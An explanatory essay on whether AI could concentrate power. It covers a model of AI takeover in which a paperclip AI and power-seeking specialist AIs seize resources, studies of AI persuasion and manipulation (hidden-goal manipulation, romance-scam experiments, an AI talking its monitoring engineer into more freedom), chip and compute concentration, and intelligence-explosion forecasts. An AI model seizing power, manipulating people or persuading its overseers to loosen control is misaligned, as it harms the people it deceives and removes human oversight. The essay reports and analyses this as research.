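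This can stop an AI that would profit hugely from reaching the top. Suppose people own 10 units in total, with stronger people owning more, so that everyone below strength y owns 10y² units between them, and reaching strength y costs 4y units. At the top, where y is 1, the AI would have taken 10 units and spent 4. Reaching strength 0.2, however, would cost 0.8 units, and the AI could have taken only 0.4 by then, so it could never get that far by itself. An investor who put in 0.4 units, 4 percent of the total, would cover the shortfall. Under these assumptions, a rich backer would make an AI much more dangerous.

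Gans then gives a reason why even an AI with enough resources to gain power might choose not to. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then have the same problem with its specialist that people have with AI. The specialist would want power for its own sake, become stronger than the paperclip AI, and take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. A paperclip AI that could foresee this would never switch the specialist on. It would still create research AIs, because it could withhold resources from them.

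The result depends heavily on both assumptions. Gans acknowledges that an "integrated" AI, one that could improve itself and still keep its original goals, would not need a separate specialist, which would make the paperclip takeover possible again. He leaves open whether such an AI could exist. Current practice gives some reason to think it could, since AI agents often delegate parts of a task to helpers that are usually further sessions of the same model. A forecasting system that the blogger Scott Alexander tried in mid-2026 for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* started three helpers within two minutes. If copies of a model share its aims, giving one of them power is much less risky for the original. But nobody has shown that the copies would still share those aims when the stakes were high.

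Other simplifications in Gans's model also matter. Its agents can't form coalitions, so it leaves out the collective human power that a real AI would have to overcome. They also can't give up control voluntarily, although Karnofsky expects people to do so. The restraint in the model comes entirely from a conflict of interest between the creator and the specialist. A person with a perfectly obedient AI has no such conflict, so nothing in the model would discourage a would-be dictator from switching it on.

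### Is AI better at persuading people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction about two tasks: forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They wrote that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at either, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. They think both tasks involve so much unavoidable error that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance. They were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience.

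*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this question, persuasion, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them a further 4.6 points. In a later experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

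AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, though by then the debaters had also received extra coaching against AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. These results challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. They could reply that the experiments didn't allow pasting, and that a team with prepared text would do better than one person typing.

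In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. Giving away 21 pence is hardly against a person's interest, so this result doesn't refute the prediction. The effects of the policy conversations also faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

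The closest test of self-interest concerns romance-baiting, a scam in which a criminal builds an online relationship with someone to take their money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a week-long experiment modelled on the early stages of the scam, in which 46 percent of participants complied with a task set by an AI partner, compared with 18 percent for human operators. Participants also trusted the AI more. This counts against the prediction, but an experiment can't test whether people would go on to hand over their savings.

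All research on whether AI can manipulate people has to avoid causing participants real harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They call causing such harm indefensible, so they measured changes in belief and willingness to commit money. The model changed both when its instructions gave it a hidden goal. However, the comparison group read information cards, so the study can't show whether AI manipulates people better than a trained human does. Real fraud cases may eventually provide better evidence than any experiment.

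### From one conversation to a whole electorate

The power to change what a whole electorate thinks seems much harder to gain than the ability to persuade someone who has agreed to a long conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 US voters a general-purpose chatbot to use in everyday life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

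The open conversation shifted attitudes about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, it would have moved 21 percent of votes, compared with about 1 percent for the hidden persuasion, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot found an opening to raise the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Those who encountered it changed their minds only slightly, perhaps because the chatbot mentioned it so briefly. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

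Velez and colleagues didn't compare AI with human persuaders or ask anyone to act against their own interest, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. It does support the distinction between capability and power, because the same technology had far less effect when users decided what to talk about. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election, though, and a determined company could go further than this deliberately restrained chatbot, for instance by training a model specifically to persuade.

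An AI that wanted more freedom might also need to persuade only the engineer who monitors it, rather than an electorate, in a conversation that is certain to take place. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger, and their one-to-one experiments are closer to that situation than the eight-week study is.

### Is AI better at forecasting?

The forecasting half of the prediction still held in mid-2026, but only narrowly. Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast world events, scores them on a common scale. Alexander estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, against 36 for top professional forecasters. In the site's spring tournament, which had about fifty questions such as whether the US would attack Iran, humans came first and second and an AI came third. Alexander considers AI and humans too close to separate, but if he had to guess, he would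 put AI very slightly ahead in finance and humans very slightly ahead elsewhere. He co-wrote AI 2027 and generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, so he had no obvious motive to favour their side.

AI was improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, it would catch up with individual professionals around the end of 2026. But the prediction is particularly about teams, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander estimates that the world's best team would score 40 to 50 points under ideal conditions. At the same rate, AI would reach that level between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

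AI has already beaten people in a forecasting contest in a related field. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), asked AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still collecting money, so the models couldn't have seen the results in training. According to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the best models did better than the 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors who made the same forecasts. Crowdfunding isn't geopolitics, and experienced managers aren't necessarily trained forecasters, so the prediction doesn't cover this result either.

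It may become hard to say what would count as AI beating human forecasters. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that human forecasting will improve with better data, training and tools, including some from AI research. That is sensible, but a human team that could consult the best AI forecaster could copy its answers and would never fall far behind. The prediction is therefore meaningful only if the team's tools stay simple, as the original wording requires.

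They also don't show how big a lead would matter. Alexander made three rough estimates of how good a forecaster could become. Suppose a prediction market, where people bet on events, gives a 50 percent chance to something that will happen. On his estimates, the best possible AI would give it a 54 to 62 percent chance. He thinks such an AI would also be better at noticing dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, which could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

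One startup founder's experience shows the limits of forecasting skill alone. He told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Growing the $2 million by the same factor would have produced more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether he could do that, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

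## How concentrated are AI chips, models and money?

How long an advantage from AI lasts depends on who else has the chips, models and money to build and run similar AI. The industry is most concentrated in chipmaking, less so in chip ownership, and least in chip use. One company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Five companies own about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the world's total.

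### Who makes the chips

An AI chip contains a processor and stacks of fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, which are joined in a manufacturing step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's advanced processors.

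Memory and packaging were therefore the main limits on the supply of AI chips that year. A newcomer with a good design would have found the processor easier to buy than memory or packaging, since the four designers left less than a tenth of those two for everyone else. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, but memory has risen from 52 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

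The four designers compete, so their combined share doesn't give any one of them control. Nvidia sells to cloud companies and developers, while Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres. Google's chips, called TPUs, are becoming a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. That is more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

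### Who owns the compute

The hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Every hyperscaler except Meta has a large business renting compute to other companies.

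Epoch AI pieced these figures together from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains that it uses "ownership" loosely. Epoch credits some data centres to a technology company even though outside investors or property developers own part of them. It also counts a chip from when its maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

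Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading US hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding 660,000 would raise China's share to about 8 percent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* goes by location instead of owner, and estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's exact share is uncertain, but the American lead is large on either measure.

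Governments and universities used to own a larger share of the world's AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies rapidly increased their share of total performance as these machines turned from scientific tools into industrial ones. A government that wanted to train a leading model today would probably need to use machines owned by companies.

### Who uses it

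OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that trains and runs their models. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Google DeepMind's parent company owns more compute than anyone, but rents much of it to customers and needs some of the rest for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each developer uses separately from how much it owns, counting research, training and running models for customers.

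| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because the chips also improved, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold.

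The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. To turn that into a share, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the world's compute was running. If chips take three months to install, the total was about 16 million and the five developers used 38 percent of it. If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to 51 percent. Neither share includes the compute that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, which could add 5 percentage points. Epoch's conclusion that the five probably used less than half is therefore reasonable but uncertain.

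The remaining compute runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators, biology software and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Some of its owners could redirect it. Meta, for instance, moved sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025. If Google had given DeepMind all of its working chips, DeepMind would have had more than twice as much compute as OpenAI. Google was never likely to do this, because it would have lost its cloud revenue and broken many contracts, but figures for current use understate how much compute the largest owners could use if they were desperate enough.

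### How the answer depends on the market

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Taking the five developers as the whole market and using Epoch's medians gives:

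28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

That is well above the threshold. But if the market is all 16 million working H100-equivalents, the same five companies contribute far less:

10.89² + 9.89² + 7.44² + 6.23² + 3.84² ≈ 325

Other users would add to the second total. If none was larger than SpaceXAI, the full index would be at most about 560, which is still very low.

Any list of five firms scores at least 2,000, even if they share the market equally. That is above the threshold, so the first result is also less striking than it looks. The index for ownership falls between the two results. Google has 25 percent and the other four hyperscalers share 46 percent, so the index must be at least 1,150.

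Which market to use depends on the question. The five developers are the better market for judging who could train the most powerful model next year, since a company that uses its chips to recommend videos isn't really competing to do that. If the question is whether a few developers could cut everyone else off from AI, it is better to count all compute, because their customers could run other models on other machines. The index was designed for judging mergers, and regulators can learn something about prices from a high score but little about political power.

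### Could two developers take most of the compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the world's. Epoch illustrates where that could lead. Suppose the two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

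share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It reaches 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80.

The trend can't last a sixth year, since the formula would then give 112 percent, and it would probably slow down sooner. While the two developers are fairly small, they can grow by outbidding other customers for chips that the factories are making anyway. Once they use most of the world's compute, they will have few customers left to outbid and can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

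Epoch calculates that continuing to quadruple from that point would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even as chips improve. Investment was already heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch thinks it could keep doubling only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. If the supply of compute grew more slowly, the two developers would have less of it, but not necessarily a smaller share, because everyone else would face the same shortage.

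By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still seemed to be gaining share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, and that its spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, though, because newer chips do more per dollar, while the hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

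The hyperscalers are trying to build enough to meet demand. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The four companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024 (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). But Microsoft's finance chief told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

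This pace is hard to sustain. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to about $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to keep building, but their businesses no longer bring in enough to pay for ever larger budgets.

### Customers and revenue

Sales to businesses look more concentrated than compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88 percent of businesses' use of large language models, according to a widely quoted figure from a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo has an obvious interest in how the three companies rank and a weaker one in their combined share, but a figure from a source with no stake would be better.

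Revenue is similarly concentrated. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue understates how many people use Chinese models, because many are open-weight and free to run, though they trail the best closed models by some months.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. Together that is about a tenth of 1 percent of world output, so these companies are still far from controlling the economy. But they earn this revenue with few people. Epoch estimated in May that Anthropic brought in about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology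 company among the world's 2,000 largest public firms.

Anthropic gave more detail about its finances in November 2026, when it updated the filing for its planned public share sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year before. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic would have little reason to charge less if its hold on its customers were secure, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that they can leave at any time.

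### Renting from competitors

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and can't easily back out. The total is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, but only $70 billion is due within a year, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Much of the money will go to companies that develop competing models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the amounts in an earlier draft of the filing: $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, plus at least $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. In May, Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built to train its own models.

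*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values two agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Either company can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first agreement. Anthropic's short-term compute cost $5 billion in the third quarter, about half of Epoch's estimate of its total spending on compute and infrastructure. Suddenly losing that short-term compute would hurt Anthropic, which gives its suppliers some leverage.

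These deals also help explain how the use of chips could become more concentrated than their ownership. A company with spare chips and a less popular model can often earn more by renting the chips to a competitor than by running its own model on them. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business. If more companies rent out their chips, compute will tend to go to whichever developer has the most paying customers, no matter who owns the chips.

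Anthropic also wants to depend less on renting. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's plan to set up its own data centres. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects these to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

### Why so few companies can compete

High fixed costs are one reason for this concentration. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so a half-empty one costs almost as much as a full one. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, which cost the same however many people use the finished model. A competitor with a tenth of OpenAI's customers would need as much compute to match its research, but would have a tenth of the revenue to pay for it.

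Scarcity makes this worse for latecomers, because large buyers reserve supplies years in advance. At the end of September 2026, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases of equipment, energy and other supplies. Companies that need chips at short notice have to take what is left. Anthropic disclosed that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, and a smaller company would probably get even worse terms.

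Companies that already have powerful partners also find it easier to raise money. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, although its revenue was then below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind the programme. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion of this to a separate company set up to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the lease payments repaying the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt, and Google has given similar support for the rent on five data centres.

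The interest rates suggest how much such support is worth. Most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75 percent, while those without Broadcom's promise wanted 8.5 percent. The difference overstates the value of the promise somewhat, since the protected lenders also get their money back first. Epoch concludes from the deal that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back frontier developers soon. The deal looks less encouraging for a new company with no Broadcom or Google to back its debts.

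Raising money from many investors doesn't necessarily spread control among them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. On his reading of the filing, a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company even after it goes public, as long as enough of them stay.

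## Could one developer's lead become dominance?

A few months' lead doesn't usually let a company dominate an industry, because competitors copy what works. AI could be an exception if it does the research that makes AI better. The leading developer would then have the best researchers as well as the best product, and could use them to pull further ahead. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

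### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom expressed the feedback as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty

At first, human researchers supply all the effort to improve an AI system. Once the system can do research, it adds to that effort, and adds more as it improves. If the difficulty of making further improvements stays the same, the system's intelligence grows exponentially. Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and its research raises the score by 10 percent a month. It reaches 200 after about seven months and 400 after another seven.

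But difficulty may rise too, as Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If difficulty doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the system in the example keeps gaining 10 points a month, so its intelligence grows steadily rather than explosively. Getting from 100 to 200 takes ten months, and getting from 200 to 400 takes twenty.

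Benthall also argues that we should expect difficulty to rise because prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence, has limits. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and its hardware limits how fast it can calculate. Beyond that, it needs new data, which it has to collect from the world. These limits are real, but they matter only if AI is near them, and Benthall doesn't estimate how near it is. In 2025 it didn't seem to be very near. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level was falling about threefold a year.

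### A model with two exponents

More recent work replaces Bostrom's "difficulty" with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work AI can do with a given amount of compute, and let L be the number of researchers. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number may not double the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software is four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

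When AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers, since the same chips can run twice as many AIs if each needs half the compute. L is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table gives an example of each, assuming that software performance initially doubles in six months and the number of chips is fixed.

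| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 (ratio 1.5) | λ = β (ratio 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 (ratio 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 6 months | 29 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.6 years | 5 years | 12.3 years |

With a ratio of 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that, in the model, infinitely many of them fit into 38 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He points out that the usual equations leave out the "generation time", which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, software can never become infinitely good in a finite time.

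Software can still improve extremely fast. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first four improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, software is 1,024 times as good. So a minimum generation time rules out the model's most absurd prediction, but not an explosion in the ordinary sense.

### How large is the ratio?

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate what would happen once AI does all the research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

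Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that these estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. Small errors matter because a ratio slightly above 1 gives acceleration and one slightly below 1 gives a slowdown. The data also come from years when researchers had more and more compute for their experiments. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of automated researchers would grow much faster than the number of chips, and nobody has observed research under those conditions.

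Another weakness of the standard models is what A measures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises them for measuring research in units of efficiency, which blurs the difference between cheaper AI and more capable AI. A thousand cheap copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would. Ord considers the efficiency models a lower bound, since developers could improve AI's intelligence as well as its efficiency. That seems right if better ideas are available, but not if the research needs abilities that nobody knows how to train.

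### How six months can become a 64-fold gap

Even if every developer's software improves at the same accelerating pace, a fixed delay between them becomes a growing gap. The size of the gap depends on how often performance doubles:

gap = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If performance doubles every six months, a rival that is six months behind has software half as good as the leader's. If it doubles every month, the same six-month gap makes the leader's software 64 times as good as the rival's. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

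In the milder version in the table's left-hand column, a rival six months behind trails by a factor of 2 when the leader completes its first doubling and by a factor of about 13 when the leader completes its tenth. In the right-hand column, where progress slows, the same delay leaves the rival only about 15 percent behind by the tenth doubling. Exponential growth alone doesn't widen the ratio, so a claim that AI is "growing exponentially" isn't enough to show that one developer will dominate.

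A rival could make up for a twofold gap by using twice as many chips, but could hardly do so for a 64-fold gap, since at the end of 2025 the largest of the five leading developers used less than three times as much compute as the smallest. However, the gap lasts only while the leader keeps improving quickly. If the leader's software reaches a limit, a rival still six months behind reaches the same limit six months later.

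The delay could also change. Copying is often quicker than discovering, so a follower might catch up sooner than it would by working alone. But a leader that stopped releasing its models would give competitors less to copy.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI already does a lot of the work at leading developers. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

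OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar changes. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked, up from less than one before June. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

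Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A year at that rate would raise daily use per researcher from $600 to about $2.5 million, so the trend can't last long. The trend also measures how much AI the researchers use rather than what they get from it. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

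Thomas Kwa of METR explains why producing much more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't go any faster, even instant coding would only double their output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The best evidence on actual progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

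The "twice as fast" estimate is imprecise. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

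Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. If so, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that competitors could use as soon as they learned it.

### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

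The group's main evidence is METR's estimate. They calculate that if AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, it makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Several simple extrapolations give dates for a superhuman researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One extends the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, and gives late 2027. Another uses employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if it counts only the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

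The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share assumptions and rely heavily on what is happening at one company. The model had also just failed badly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident in forecasts that had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues haven't reached a firm conclusion about what went wrong. They deserve credit for changing their minds quickly, but a model that missed by this much in three months could miss again in either direction.

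Other forecasters have moved the same way, though not always as far. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published before METR's assessment, puts the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

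### What could slow the feedback down

Chan and colleagues think that once AI can do expert-level research at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. In the growth model, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1, but only about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and less than 6 times as fast if it is 0.25.

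Trammell argued in July 2026 that it would be hard to divide research among millions of AIs. This challenges the model itself, which assumes that each doubling of the workforce helps as much as the last. If there are only so many useful tasks to do at once, λ falls as the workforce grows, and eventually another million AI researchers add almost nothing. A developer could instead use its compute to run fewer researchers that think faster or better. They would be easier to coordinate, but they would still have to wait for their experiments.

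Those experiments need compute. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, and AI researchers might find ways to predict more. But if an idea's benefit appears only in a very large model, a million researchers sharing the same supply of chips will have to take turns using them.

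Training takes time too, and the longest runs last three months or more. Developers can save time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it isn't clear how much they can improve a model this way. New hardware takes even longer, because better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Sales of AI computing power are growing very fast for an industry that has to build factories, but far more slowly than software would in the extreme case where it doubles every month.

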